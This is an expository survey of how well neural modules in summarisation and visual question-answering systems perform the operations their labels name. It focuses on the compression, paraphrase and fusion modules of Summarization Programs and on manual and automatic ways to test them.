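# Testing Whether Neural Modules Do What Their Labels Say

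## Modules, labels and what it means for a module to be faithful

Some language-processing systems are built from smaller components, each named after an operation, such as "compression", "paraphrase", "fusion" or "find". Developers offer these names as an explanation of the system's output, since a reader who sees which components ran, and in what order, should know how the system produced it. The explanation holds only if each component performs the operation it is named after. For example, a summariser might list "fusion", which means merging the content of two sentences into one, as the step behind a sentence that only shortens the first source sentence and uses nothing from the second. The resulting sentence may still be good, but the explanation of how it was produced is wrong. Saha, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Summarization Programs*, list this among the most common faults they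 found when reading their own system's output, and estimate that about one fusion step in five may involve no fusion.

A *module* is a component with its own input and output. Its *label* is the name of the operation readers expect it to perform. The *program* specifies which modules run, on what input and in what order. An *intermediate output* is whatever one module passes to the next before the final answer.

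In Saha and colleagues' system, the program is a set of trees, one for each sentence of the summary. The leaves of a tree are sentences from the source document, the root is the finished summary sentence, and every node in between is a sentence that a module wrote. Each edge is labeled with an operation. Compression and paraphrase each take one sentence and return one, while fusion takes two and returns one. So compression(fusion(D1, D2)) means the system merged the document's first two sentences and then shortened the result. A person can read every intermediate output, which is unusual. In many modular systems, the modules exchange heat maps over an image or probabilities over the words of a passage.

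### Where the designs came from

The idea that summarising consists of named operations is older than neural modules. In *Cut and Paste Based Text Summarization*, Jing and McKeown (2000) compared 30 articles with summaries by professional writers and identified six operations: cutting phrases from a sentence, combining sentences, changing the syntax, paraphrasing words, making a description more general or more specific, and reordering. They also used a program, first described in 1999, to trace each phrase of a summary back to its likely place in the article. Its results on 300 human-written abstracts indicated that the writers had composed 19% of the sentences from scratch, so the six operations did not account for every sentence. Jing and McKeown presented their scheme as a computational model and did not claim that people summarise this way.

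They built modules for two of the operations, reduction and combination. The reduction module removed a phrase only if the grammar didn't require it, its links to the surrounding text showed that the context didn't depend on it, and a corpus showed that professionals were reasonably likely to cut such phrases. Sometimes no phrase qualified and the "reduced" sentence was identical to the original, so even this label was not always true of the output, though an engineer could read the rules and see why.

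Neural module networks gave up that advantage so that their modules could be learned. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015), Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues answered questions about images by turning each question into a program of small trainable networks. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", two "attend" modules produce heat maps locating the red shapes and the circles, "re-attend[above]" shifts the circle map upward, "combine" intersects the two maps, and "measure" checks whether anything remains. A follow-up, *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016), extended the method to databases and let the system learn which program to choose.

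The follow-up gives the formulas for its modules, and they show how little a label can rest on. The module called "find", applied to a word *i*, computes

find[*i*] = softmax(a ⊙ σ(Bvⁱ ⊕ CW ⊕ d)).

W holds the features of every position in the image, vⁱ is a learned vector for the word, and a, B, C and d are further learned weights. The symbols ⊕ and ⊙ stand for elementwise addition and multiplication, σ sets negative values to zero, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The formula can score positions for a given word in many ways, depending on the weights, and nothing in it requires the module to find what the word names. The module called "relate" has nearly the same formula, with one extra term for the region that an earlier module picked out. The module called "and" has no weights and multiplies its input maps position by position. Its label describes its formula, whereas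 "find" and "relate" describe what the designers intended those modules to do. Andreas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, unlike in formal semantics, the behaviour of their primitive functions "is itself unknown".

### Three ways to make a module

Developers can train each module separately, on data for one operation. Saha and colleagues did this for fusion and compression. For fusion, they fine-tuned BART, a pretrained text generator, on cases in which one sentence of a news summary lined up with two sentences of the article. For compression, they used a large corpus of long sentences paired with shortened ones. Their paraphrase module was a public model that someone else had trained to paraphrase. Training on examples of an operation gives a module's label some support, but how much depends on the quality of the examples. In the fusion data, a heuristic matched summary sentences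 to article sentences, so a summary sentence may not draw on both of the sentences it was matched to.

Alternatively, developers train all the modules together and mark only the final answer right or wrong, which is called *end-task supervision*. Andreas and colleagues gave their networks images, questions and answers, but nothing about what any module should output along the way. They expected the modules to specialise, writing in their 2015 paper that specialisation "arises naturally from the training objective", but they did not measure this module by module. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues did so in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020) and found that end-task supervision did not produce modules that perform their intended operations.

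The newest way to build modules is to prompt a general language model with a different instruction for each role. The model is not trained for the operation, so the label exists only in the wording of the prompt. A fusion module in a Summarization Program receives only two sentences of the document, but a prompted model often receives the whole original input and can reach its answer without using the intermediate output it has just written. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tests whether the model uses that output. The model writes an intermediate structure, such as a grading rubric, together with a decision. The experimenters then replace a faulty rubric with a corrected one and prompt the model again to see whether the decision changes to match. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule computes the decision from the structure, for example by adding up item scores, so that each edit leads to exactly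 one correct decision.

### What counts as faithful

*Module faithfulness* is the degree to which a module performs the operation its label names. Subramanian and colleagues introduced the idea as "module-wise faithfulness". They judge a module by whether its outputs in the trained system resemble what a person reading the program would expect. They give the system the correct program during evaluation, so that a misread question does not count against the modules. Saha and colleagues define the property more loosely, as whether modules perform their expected operations.

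The two definitions are similar but have slightly different requirements. "Find the dogs" has one correct result for a given picture, so Subramanian and colleagues can compare the output with an answer key. For "Compress this sentence," an evaluator can only check whether the output is a compression of the input, because many results are acceptable.

A module's faithfulness is different from the factuality of its output. The terms are easy to confuse because writers on summarisation often call a summary "faithful" when it states only what the source supports. Saha and colleagues reserve the word "factuality" for that. A fusion module that copies one source sentence and drops the other produces factual output but hasn't fused anything. If it merges both sentences but credits one person with what another did, it has performed fusion, though the result is false.

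A correct final answer does not show that the modules worked as labelled, either. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of the sentence "All the dogs are black", paired with a picture in which one dog is not. The program should find all the dogs, keep the black ones, and compare the two counts. Their basic network correctly answered that the sentence is false, but its "find" module missed one of the dogs because the network had merged finding and filtering into a single step. Conversely, modules that all work as labelled will give a wrong answer if the program is wrong.

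An explanation can also be useful without being faithful, and so can a module. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users make better decisions because they learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Berlot-Attwell (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, a review of systems that answer questions about images, mentions a network in which one module ended up as a preprocessing step for the others. That module may well have helped the network, but it did not perform the function it was named for.

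### Three questions about one label

"Does the module do what its label says?" bundles together three questions that need different evidence.

One is whether the module performs the named operation at all. The fusion step that ignores a sentence fails here.

Another question is whether the module performs only that operation. Berlot-Attwell gives the example of "red objects left of the cube", for which the program should find the cube, move to whatever lies left of it, and then keep what is red. If the "relate" module also receives information about the word "red", it may learn to pick out things that are both to the left and red. Its name is then misleading, because it filters as well as relates. How much this matters depends on the operation. An overlap between "find" and "filter" is a defect because they are meant to be distinct, but sentence operations overlap by nature. Saha and colleagues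 wanted their fusion module to remove unimportant information while merging, which is already a kind of compression, and Jing and McKeown observed that professionals apply several operations at once. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know in advance whether a module performs only its named function, so their evaluation records how often each module performs each of the operations.

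The remaining question is whether the module performs its operation on the inputs it receives in use. A module can work well in the combinations used in training and badly in others. Berlot-Attwell reports a test in which researchers trained a module network on questions about simple three-dimensional shapes, then asked it questions that combined familiar steps in new ways. The network failed to generalise even when given the correct programs, which suggests that its modules do not work as intended when rearranged. A different design handled nearly all the new questions under the same conditions, so the weakness is not inherent to module networks.

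### Plausible explanations and degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg's main concern is the difference between *faithful* explanations, which accurately represent the reasoning process behind a model's output, and *plausible* ones, which people find convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other, and one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The distinction is especially important for module labels, which are plausible almost by construction because developers pick familiar words for familiar operations. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against trusting a system because its design looks interpretable, since someone still has to verify the claim that it is "inherently interpretable".

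They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input on which the two diverge. Such counterexamples show little about whether the explanation is good enough to use. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and on which regions of the input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to attributions, which are scores for how much each part of an input contributed to an output. It defines an attribution as faithful, relative to a stated set of input changes and a stated tolerance, if the scores predict the effects of those changes within that tolerance and training has prepared the model for inputs changed in that way. Claims about modules can take the same form, since "this module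 fuses" is hardly testable until someone adds how often and on what sentences.

Nearly all the work on modules conflicts with one of Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendations. They hold that tests of faithfulness should involve neither human judgement of the explanation nor human-made answer keys, because people cannot see a model's reasoning and will reward whatever matches their own idea of what it should do. Subramanian and colleagues use answer keys, and Saha and colleagues use human judges. Both methods are defensible because a label states only what the module should do, which is narrower than a full explanation. A person can check whether one sentence merges two others without knowing anything about the network that wrote it. But the objection still partly applies, because these tests don't show how the module arrived at its output. They can give the same score to a "find" module that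 looks for dogs and misses one as to a module that looks only for black dogs.

### What a wrong label costs

Developers use programs to trace errors. Saha and colleagues show a summary that wrongly contains the words "on Monday", and the tree behind it shows exactly which step introduced them. This works when each module performs only its own operation. Subramanian and colleagues point out that when one module performs several operations, it is hard to tell which module caused a failure. In the dog example, a developer who notices mistakes about colour will naturally inspect "filter", because the program puts the decision about colour there, but the fault is in "find".

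A wrong label also leads people to mispredict what a module will do. Andreas and colleagues suggested in 2015 that outside users might combine trained modules into new queries, such as one for pictures that contain a cat and no dog. These users would have to rely entirely on the labels. If "find[dogs]" has learned to return only black dogs, anyone who uses it to count dogs will get too low a number when a picture includes dogs of other colors, and nothing in the program will reveal the error.

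The system's score may not reveal the problem either. When Subramanian and colleagues tested three of their image networks on programs unlike those in training, the least faithful network tended to do best.

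## Checking compression, paraphrase and fusion by hand

Every step in a Summarization Program is an English sentence, so people can check the labels by reading. Saha and colleagues had two experts mark which operations each of the 107 module outputs in 20 programs performed, and called the modules "highly faithful" based on the results. That description is fair for inferring what a module did from its label, but much less so for inferring which module removed a missing detail, because all three modules remove details.

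### Where the three modules came from

The compression and fusion modules are separately trained copies of BART-large, a 2019 model with about 400 million parameters. Where each module came from explains much of what the experts later found.

The compression examples come from *Overcoming the Lack of Parallel Data in Sentence Compression* (Filippova and Altun, 2013). At the time, the main collections of sentences paired with shortened versions held only one or two thousand pairs each. Filippova and Altun built a larger one from news articles, whose headlines usually resemble their first sentences. Headlines often lack a main verb or words like "the", so they are poor examples of normal sentences. For this reason, they used the headline only as a guide to which words of the first sentence to keep.

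Their procedure first discards unsuitable pairs, such as those where the headline is a question or contains a noun or verb that the sentence lacks. It then parses the sentence into a tree that links each word to the word it depends on, marks the parts that match the headline, and keeps the smallest connected piece of the tree that includes all of them. For the headline "British soldier killed in Afghanistan", the result is "A British soldier was killed in a blast in Afghanistan". The blast stays, although the headline omits it, because it connects the killing to Afghanistan in the parse. The corpus has 250,000 pairs. On five-point scales, human raters scored 50 of the extracted sentences and the original headlines about equally for readability (4.26 against 4.36) and informativeness (3.70 against 3.86).

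In every pair, the short sentence consists of words from the long one in their original order, so the corpus contains only examples of deletion. Because the procedure treats "not" as part of its verb, no training example keeps a verb but drops its negation. Other deletions can still change a sentence's meaning. In the example above, the original sentence attributes the news to Britain's Ministry of Defense, while the compressed version states it as fact.

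The fusion examples come from a matching method that *Scoring Sentence Singletons and Pairs for Abstractive Summarization* (Lebanoff, Song and colleagues, 2019) applied to news articles with human-written summaries. For each summary sentence, the method finds the article sentence with the greatest word overlap and crosses out the words they share. It repeats this with the remaining words until no unused article sentence shares at least two content words with the summary sentence. Only the first two matches go into the training data.

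In one of their examples, the first article sentence is "The bombing killed 58 people." The second reports that a Pakistani diplomat and a former intelligence chief denied the agency's involvement in the attack. The human summary has "Pakistan denies its spy agency helped plan bombing that killed 58". The writer merged the two sentences (fusion), dropped both men's names (compression) and reworded the denial (paraphrase). A module trained on examples like this one learns all three operations together, whatever its label.

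The matching method could also train the fusion module to ignore one of its inputs or to add material found in neither. A second sentence can qualify on as few as two shared content words, so it may contribute almost nothing to the summary sentence. When a summary sentence draws on three or more article sentences, the method keeps only two, so the training target can contain facts that appear in neither input. Summary sentences of this second kind are probably common, since Lebanoff and colleagues found that between 60% and 85% of summary sentences, depending on the dataset, came from one or two source sentences, and only a small part of the remainder had no match. Unless Saha and colleagues cleaned the data further, their fusion module learned from both kinds of flawed example.

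Earlier results also suggested that fusion is the hardest of the three. Lebanoff and colleagues trained an older kind of text generator to shorten single sentences and merge pairs. On CNN/Daily Mail, a standard collection of news articles with multi-sentence summaries, about 77% of the selections were pairs. The rewritten summaries there had lower single-word overlap scores with the human summaries (37.15) than the unedited selected sentences did (41.13). On XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, only 28% of the selections were pairs, and rewriting helped. Lebanoff and colleagues suggested that such generators need to get better at fusion, because training rewards fluent sentences more than keeping the important content.

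The paraphrase module is a version of PEGASUS, a Google text generator, that one developer had fine-tuned for paraphrasing. In the public description, *pegasus_paraphrase*, Rajauria doesn't name the training data but gives ten outputs for one input, "The ultimate test of your knowledge is your capacity to convey it to another." One output keeps everything. The other nine leave out "to another", and three of those also leave out "ultimate". A close reader of the description could have predicted that this module would compress as well as paraphrase.

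### How SP-Search builds a tree

SP-Search is the program that assembles the trees. It starts from a summary that a person has already written and looks for a sequence of module steps that comes close to reproducing it. Its yardstick is ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest sequence of words that two sentences share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words and the two sentences have m and n words, the usual balanced form of the score is

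ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n).

For each sentence of the human summary, which serves as the target, the search proceeds as follows.

1. It ranks the article's sentences by how many words they share with the summary and keeps the top few.
2. It lists the operations it could run on them: compress one, paraphrase one, or fuse two. Operations whose inputs already resemble the target go to the front of the queue.
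3. It runs the operation at the front. The module generates five candidate sentences, and the search keeps the one with the highest ROUGE-L score against the target.
4. If the new sentence scores higher than the sentences that went into it, the search can use it as an input for further operations, which join the queue.
5. When the queue is empty or the search reaches its limit, the highest-scoring sentence becomes the root of the tree.

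Suppose the human wrote a sentence that draws on the article's first and third sentences. The search might fuse those two into a sentence closer to the target than either original, then compress it to get closer still. The resulting tree would be compression(fusion(D1, D3)).

The trees describe a possible way to produce the human summary, which may not be how its writer produced it. Saha and colleagues also fine-tuned another BART model on the trees so that it could write a program for an article with no human summary. The same three modules then carry out that program.

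### What the experts recorded

The two experts marked every operation used in each output and whether the output contained non-factual content. A sentence could count as both compression and paraphrase, so the rates in a row can add up to more than 1. The first column of numbers shows how many outputs came from each module.

| Module | Outputs | Compression | Paraphrase | Fusion | Non-factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
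| Compression | 28 | 0.98 | 0.05 | – | 0.00 |
| Paraphrase | 25 | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | 0.04 |
| Fusion | 54 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The dashes are there because the compression and paraphrase modules read only one sentence and have nothing to merge it with.

The case for "highly faithful" rests on the diagonal values, which show how often each module did what its label says. These are 0.98 for compression, 0.90 for paraphrase and 0.80 for fusion, so the fusion label is wrong about one time in five.

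The compression module comes closest to doing only what its name describes. At least 93% of its outputs compress without paraphrasing, as expected from a model trained only on deletions. The experts found no false content in its outputs, though it isn't clear whether they would have counted a dropped attribution as false.

The paraphrase module, by contrast, often removes content. Since 90% of its outputs paraphrase and 68% compress, at least 58% must do both, and at most 32% can be paraphrases that keep all the content. Most people would expect a paraphrase to preserve the meaning of a sentence, so a reader who sees "paraphrase" on an edge will assume that nothing was lost at that step, which is usually false.

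Fusion outputs involve about two operations on average, and at least 66% involve both fusion and compression. This overlap is partly by design. The experts also marked a fifth of the outputs as non-factual, which is harder to defend. A fifth of the outputs did not fuse, but these are not necessarily the same sentences, since an output can fail as fusion and still be true.

### Starting from the operation instead of the label

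The table shows how often each module compressed, paraphrased or fused sentences. A developer looking for the source of a fault also needs to know how often a compressed sentence came from the compression module. Saha and colleagues do not report this, but readers can estimate it by multiplying each rate in the table by the number of outputs in its row. For example, the fusion module compressed something in 86% of its 54 outputs, or about 46.

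| Operation | By the compression module | By the paraphrase module | By the fusion module | Total | Share under its own label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 27.4 | 17.0 | 46.4 | 91 | 30% |
| Paraphrase | 1.4 | 22.5 | 24.3 | 48 | 47% |
| Fusion | – | – | 43.2 | 43 | 100% |

Only about 27 of the 91 cases of compression happened in the compression module. More than half of the 91 happened in the fusion module, which also did slightly more of the paraphrasing than the paraphrase module.

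These shares depend partly on how often the search used each module, and it used fusion about twice as often as either of the others. If it had used all three equally, the compression module would have done 39% of the compression and the paraphrase module 64% of the paraphrasing. So uneven use explains much of the paraphrase result but less of the compression result, since the other two modules would still have done most of the compression.

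Inaccurate labels do limited damage in a single summary because a careful reader can compare the intermediate sentences and find the step where a qualification disappeared, without trusting the label. The labels mislead more when people use them without the text, for example by counting them to learn what summarising consists of. Compression labels appear on 28 of the 107 steps (26%), but the experts marked compression in about 85% of the steps. Someone who counted labels would wrongly conclude that summary writing is mostly fusion with occasional shortening.

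The search relies on these labels. Saha and colleagues do not allow it to run the compression module on a sentence that module has just produced, but it can still compress twice in a row under different labels. It can compress a sentence and then paraphrase it, and the paraphrase module also compresses in about two-thirds of cases. It can also compress a fused sentence, which the fusion module has usually compressed somewhat already.

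Some of this overlap comes from the operations rather than the modules, and researchers draw the boundaries between the operations in different places. Filippova and Altun define sentence compression as a kind of paraphrasing, even though their own corpus contains only deletions. Lebanoff and colleagues separate compression from fusion by the number of source sentences, so a heavily reworded version of one sentence would still be compression. Experts could also disagree about two of Rajauria's example outputs, which leave out "to another" but have exactly as many words as the input because they replace other words with longer phrases. These would count as compression if it means losing content, but not if it means getting shorter. If the operations overlap this much, the problem is with the labels rather than the modules, because the three names suggest three separate jobs and the modules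 mostly do two or three at once.

### How precise the rates are

The table rests on few outputs. A Wilson interval, a standard way to put a margin of error on a proportion, gives these approximate 95% ranges for the diagonal:

| Module performing its own operation | Rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compression (28 outputs) | 0.98 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Paraphrase (25 outputs) | 0.90 | 0.72 to 0.97 |
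| Fusion (54 outputs) | 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.89 |

The fusion module's true rate of failing to fuse could be anywhere from about one in ten to nearly one in three. The intervals for paraphrase and fusion overlap too much to tell from the table which module is more faithful to its label. The paraphrase module's compression rate, measured at 0.68, could be anywhere between about 0.48 and 0.83. The compression module made no factual errors in 28 outputs, but this is weak evidence of its factuality because it is compatible with a true error rate of up to 12%.

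The real uncertainty is larger than these ranges suggest, because the formula assumes that the outputs are independent, and the 107 outputs come from only 20 programs. Steps in one program work on the same article, and one step often takes its input from another, so several steps may fail together if the article is confusing. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of outputs per program and ρ is how strongly outputs from the same program resemble each other. With 54 fusion outputs in 20 programs, k is 2.7. A modest ρ of 0.2 would leave the 54 outputs with about as much information as 40 independent ones. The actual value of ρ can't be calculated from the table, but it is unlikely to be zero.

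It is also hard to tell how consistently the experts applied their categories, because Saha and colleagues do not give a standard agreement statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two people agree beyond what chance would produce. The table presumably averages the two experts' counts, since a rate of 0.90 over 25 outputs works out to 22.5 outputs. Averages can hide a great deal of disagreement. For example, the paraphrase rate for fusion outputs, 0.45 of 54, fits a case in which one expert marked 24 outputs and the other marked 25, whether they chose almost the same outputs or had none in common.

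That matters most for the off-diagonal cells, which depend on judgement calls. Two people may well disagree about whether changing "capacity" to "ability" makes a sentence a paraphrase, though they will rarely disagree about whether a sentence with half its words missing is a compression. The experts also couldn't judge fusion blind, since anyone who sees two input sentences knows which module produced the output and what it is supposed to do. Jacovi and Goldberg's worry that people reward what they expect to see therefore applies here, even though the experts answered a narrow question.

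### The search had already picked the outputs

Another problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that the experts saw only outputs that SP-Search had selected. At each step, the module wrote five sentences and the search kept the one closest to the human summary. The search then built only on steps that brought the text closer to that summary. The table therefore describes how the modules behave when a search with access to the human summary picks their best outputs.

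This kind of selection probably changes some cells more than others. Take an invented source sentence, "Officials said on Monday that a soldier was killed in a roadside blast", and suppose the human summary has "A soldier was killed in a blast". The source has a ROUGE-L score of 0.70 against that target. Here are three things a module could do with it:

| Output | What it does | ROUGE-L | Kept? |
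|---|---|---|---|
| A soldier was killed in a roadside blast | Compresses | 0.93 | Yes |
| Officials said on Monday that a soldier died in a roadside blast | Paraphrases | 0.53 | No |
| A soldier died in a blast | Paraphrases and compresses | 0.77 | Yes |

The pure paraphrase is good, but the search rejects it because "died" doesn't match the human writer's wording. In the version that also cuts the sentence, the shorter length makes up for the mismatch. Rewording alone raises the score only when it happens to match the writer's words, while cutting raises it whenever the writer left something out, as summary writers usually do. So the search may account for part of the 0.68, and the paraphrase module may compress less often without that selection. Rajauria's examples suggest that it would still tend to compress, since nine of those ten outputs dropped content without SP-Search.

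The table probably overstates how faithful and factual the fusion module's typical output is, because of the selection. If the human summary sentence draws on both inputs, an output that merges them will tend to match more of its words than an output that ignores one. Choosing the best of five then raises the rate of real fusion. It should also lower the rate of false content, because it favours sentences that resemble one a person wrote with the article at hand, though a sentence can share most of its words with a true one and still credit the wrong person.

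When the system summarises a new article, it has no human summary to compare candidates with, so it can't pick the best of five by ROUGE-L. The modules run on whatever the generated program specifies. The experts' rates come from the search, so they don't directly describe how the modules behave on new articles, which is when a user would read their labels.

### Repeating the test

All three modules are old by current standards. BART dates from 2019. The paraphraser's files date from September 2020 and are hosted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as *pegasus_paraphrase*, under Rajauria's account, tuner007 (2020). The rates are therefore weak evidence of how well a current language model would compress or fuse. It is unclear whether anyone has redone the table with newer models.

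*GenerationPrograms* (2025) applies the idea of building text from named sentence operations to prompted language models. Its prompt asks a model to answer a question about a document by writing nested function calls, with compression and fusion among the functions. The definitions differ from those of the older modules. Fusion can take any number of sentences, and both functions accept an optional instruction, such as which parts to preserve. Compression must keep the "essential content and syntactic structure" of the sentence, which would rule out much of the rewording that the 2022 fusion module did while fusing. A more precise definition gives an evaluator a clearer standard to check against, but it doesn't show that the model follows it. The rates for BART and PEGASUS don't show this either, because those modules learned their behavior from training examples, whereas a prompted function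 gets its instructions from a description.

Repeating the original test would be fairly easy. Saha and colleagues have released their compression and fusion modules, a link to the paraphraser, and the programs that SP-Search found for CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, with their intermediate sentences. They don't list the experts' marks among the contents, so a new team could label fresh outputs but couldn't check the old judgements one by one. The most useful change would be to run each module on randomly chosen sentences and label its first output, with no human summary to guide the selection. Comparing the resulting rates with the published ones would show how much the results in the table depend on the modules and how much on the search. Drawing one output from each of several hundred articles would also deal with the clustering, but labelling that many by hand would be slow, which makes automatic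 measures more attractive.

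## Automatic tests for the three sentence operations

The operation table covers only 107 outputs because two experts had to read every sentence behind it. A program could check thousands, but first someone has to turn each label into quantities that a program can measure. Some are counts of the words an output shares with its source. Others depend on whether one text *entails* another, meaning that the second must be true whenever the first is. Researchers usually have a trained model score entailment between 0 and 1, and they choose a cut-off.

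Suppose a fusion module receives two invented sentences:

- A: A fire destroyed the town's only school on Monday night.
- B: The fire started in the kitchen while the cook was making soup.

It might write any of these:

- True fusion: A fire that started in the kitchen destroyed the town's only school on Monday night.
- Copy: A fire destroyed the town's only school on Monday night.
- Shortened copy: A fire destroyed the town's only school.
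- Invented link: The cook started the fire that destroyed the town's only school.

| Measure | True fusion | Copy | Shortened copy | Invented link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length compared with A | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| Length compared with A and B together | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Share of output words that follow A's order | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| A and B together entail the output | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
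| Output entails A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Output entails B | No | No | No | No |
| Changed wording compared with A | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Content words found only in A | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Content words found only in B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The entailment answers come from reading the sentences, not from a model. Content words exclude common words such as "the", "that" and "only".

If a module copies sentence A, the copy and A entail each other, and A and B together entail the copy. But the module has performed none of the three operations, because the copy is no shorter than A, has no new wording and takes nothing from B. Any test that checks only whether the sources entail the output will therefore give this module a perfect score.

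### Compression

A compression should be shorter than its source, keep most of its words in their original order, and add nothing the source does not entail. The shortened copy meets all three conditions.

A test that checked only length and word order would accept "The fire was making soup", which uses only words from B, in B's order, and is less than half as long. Requiring B to entail the output rules that sentence out, but it doesn't limit how much a module may drop. "The fire started" passes as a compression of B even though it omits the kitchen. A stricter test could also require the output to entail B, but then the shortened copy would fail, as would every other compression that removes information.

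The word-order condition is also appropriate only if compressing a sentence means deleting words from it. It suits a module trained on Filippova and Altun's deletion-based compressions, but it penalises one that shortens a sentence by rewording it.

For a fusion module, the result depends on what the tester compares the output with. All four outputs are much shorter than A and B together, so even the verbatim copy counts as a compression of the pair. Compared with A alone, only the shortened copy counts as one. Anyone automating the operation table would have to choose the comparison first, because the choice could greatly change the fusion module's high compression rate.

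### Paraphrase

The usual test for a paraphrase is entailment in both directions plus a minimum amount of changed wording. The second condition is there to exclude copies. *ParaAMR* (2023), which describes a large collection of paraphrases, measures changed wording as

1 − (words in both sentences) / (words in either sentence).

The table uses this formula, counting each distinct word once. The shortened copy scores 0.30 even though it contains no new words, because the formula treats deletion as a change of wording. Counting only the new words in the output would avoid this.

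In *RewriteLM*, Shu, Luo and colleagues (2023) turned such conditions into an automatic rule for training a Google model to rewrite passages. A rewrite passed only if the number of word edits was at least 1.2 times the length of the source and entailment scored at least 0.7 in each direction. If the instruction was to shorten the passage, the rewrite also had to be at most 60% of the original length.

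Typical human rewrites would fail this rule. In Shu and colleagues' test set, the human paraphrases have an average edit ratio of 0.54, and the human shortenings average 0.37 and keep 80% of the original length. The thresholds would therefore be a poor definition of paraphrase or compression, but they may still be useful for training, since models of the time tended to change very little. On the whole test set, ChatGPT had an edit ratio of only 0.13, against 0.71 for the human rewrites, and still scored 0.95 and 0.87 on entailment.

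In the same data, the human shortenings scored 1.00 for entailment in both directions, just like the human paraphrases, so length distinguished shortening from paraphrasing but entailment did not. The writers may have cut only redundant words, or the entailment model may have missed small losses in passages of about 200 words.

Two-way entailment is also stricter than what people usually mean by a paraphrase. Annotators for the thesis *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) labeled pairs for both paraphrase and entailment. Of the pairs they labeled as paraphrases, 64% had entailment in both directions, 28% in only one, and 8% in neither. The thesis uses a relaxed definition of paraphrase, as does other work in the field.

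Saha and colleagues' paraphrase module could pass or fail depending on the definition used. The experts' marks put its success rate at 90%, but a two-way entailment test might pass no more than a third of its outputs, because the module so often drops content.

### Fusion

*Revisiting Sentence Union Generation as a Testbed for Text Consolidation* (2023) gives the strictest definition. It requires the *union* of two sentences to contain all their information and nothing else. The output *u* must entail each source sentence, *s₁* and *s₂*, and the two sources together must entail *u*. The true fusion in the example fails because it leaves out the cook and the soup. Most people would still call it a fusion, so the definition suits a module that has to keep everything but not one that selects content for a summary.

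Simply joining the two sentences end to end satisfies all three entailment conditions. To catch this, *Revisiting Sentence Union Generation as a Testbed for Text Consolidation* adds a measure of how much repetition the output removes:

compression rate = 1 − (output length − longer source's length) / shorter source's length.

Lengths are in content words. Joining the sentences scores 0, and returning only the longer one scores 1. Human-written unions average 0.61 because the sentences in the dataset overlap heavily. A and B share only "fire", so a complete union of them would score 0.17, barely more than joining them. The measure is much less useful for the loosely related sentences that summarisers often merge.

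A looser test checks whether each source contributed something. Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Points of Correspondence between Sentences for Abstractive Summarization*, count an output as a fusion if it contains at least two content words from each source that the other source lacks. They trained two text generators on about 100,000 fusion examples. Only 38.7% of one generator's outputs and 50.7% of the other's passed, so training on fusion examples doesn't guarantee that a model will usually fuse sentences. Joining the source sentences passed 99.7% of the time.

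The test correctly fails the copy and the shortened copy, but it passes the invented link. It would also pass a real example from Lebanoff and colleagues. The source sentences describe the actor Robert Downey Jr. walking out of an interview after a journalist began asking personal questions, but in the generated sentence Downey asks the questions. Also requiring entailment by both sources would exclude this mistake.

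Real fusions can fail the test too. "A kitchen blaze razed the town's only school" draws on both A and B, but "kitchen" is the only word it takes from B alone. The test will miss more fusions when a module rewords more of what it merges.

Comparing the output with a human summary doesn't solve the problem. In *Learning to Fuse Sentences with Transformers for Summarization*, Lebanoff, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2020) compared three versions of the better generator. On ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap with the human sentence, two versions scored 38.8 and the third scored 39.0. But the third version fused least often, at 46.5%, while the highest fusion rate was 55.8%.

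Another test is to remove one source and run the module again. If the output stays the same without B, B contributed nothing. This should expose the copy and the shortened copy without matching words. But the invented link depends on both sources, so it would pass. A module trained only on pairs might also change its output just because a single sentence is unfamiliar input.

*Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) measures how probable a word in a model's summary becomes when the model is given one source sentence or a pair, rather than comparing whole new outputs. In 16.7% of cases on CNN/Daily Mail and 6.0% on XSum, the word's probability was at least 0.5 higher with a pair than with any single sentence. Most of the apparent fusions that the researchers inspected involved choosing what to write about at the start of a summary,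 so a model can depend on both sentences without merging their content.

Combining the two-word test with entailment by both sources gives the right answer for the four outputs in the example. Adding a check for simple joining would make the combined test stronger, though heavily reworded fusions would still fail it.

### What human readers found in 2019

In *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019) studied fusion in the outputs of five general summarisers, before researchers built separate fusion modules for Summarization Programs. They used the matching method that later supplied Saha and colleagues' fusion data. They labelled a summary sentence a compression if the method matched it to one article sentence, and a fusion if it matched it to two. By this rule, between 0.8% and 24% of the systems' sentences were fusions, compared with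 32% in human summaries.

They then asked crowd workers to rate 600 apparent fusions from 100 articles, including 100 sentences from human summaries. On average, four people rated each sentence. Of the systems' fusions, 38.3% introduced incorrect facts and 21.6% were ungrammatical. Workers also recorded how each sentence merged its sources and whether the two article sentences the method had picked covered its content.

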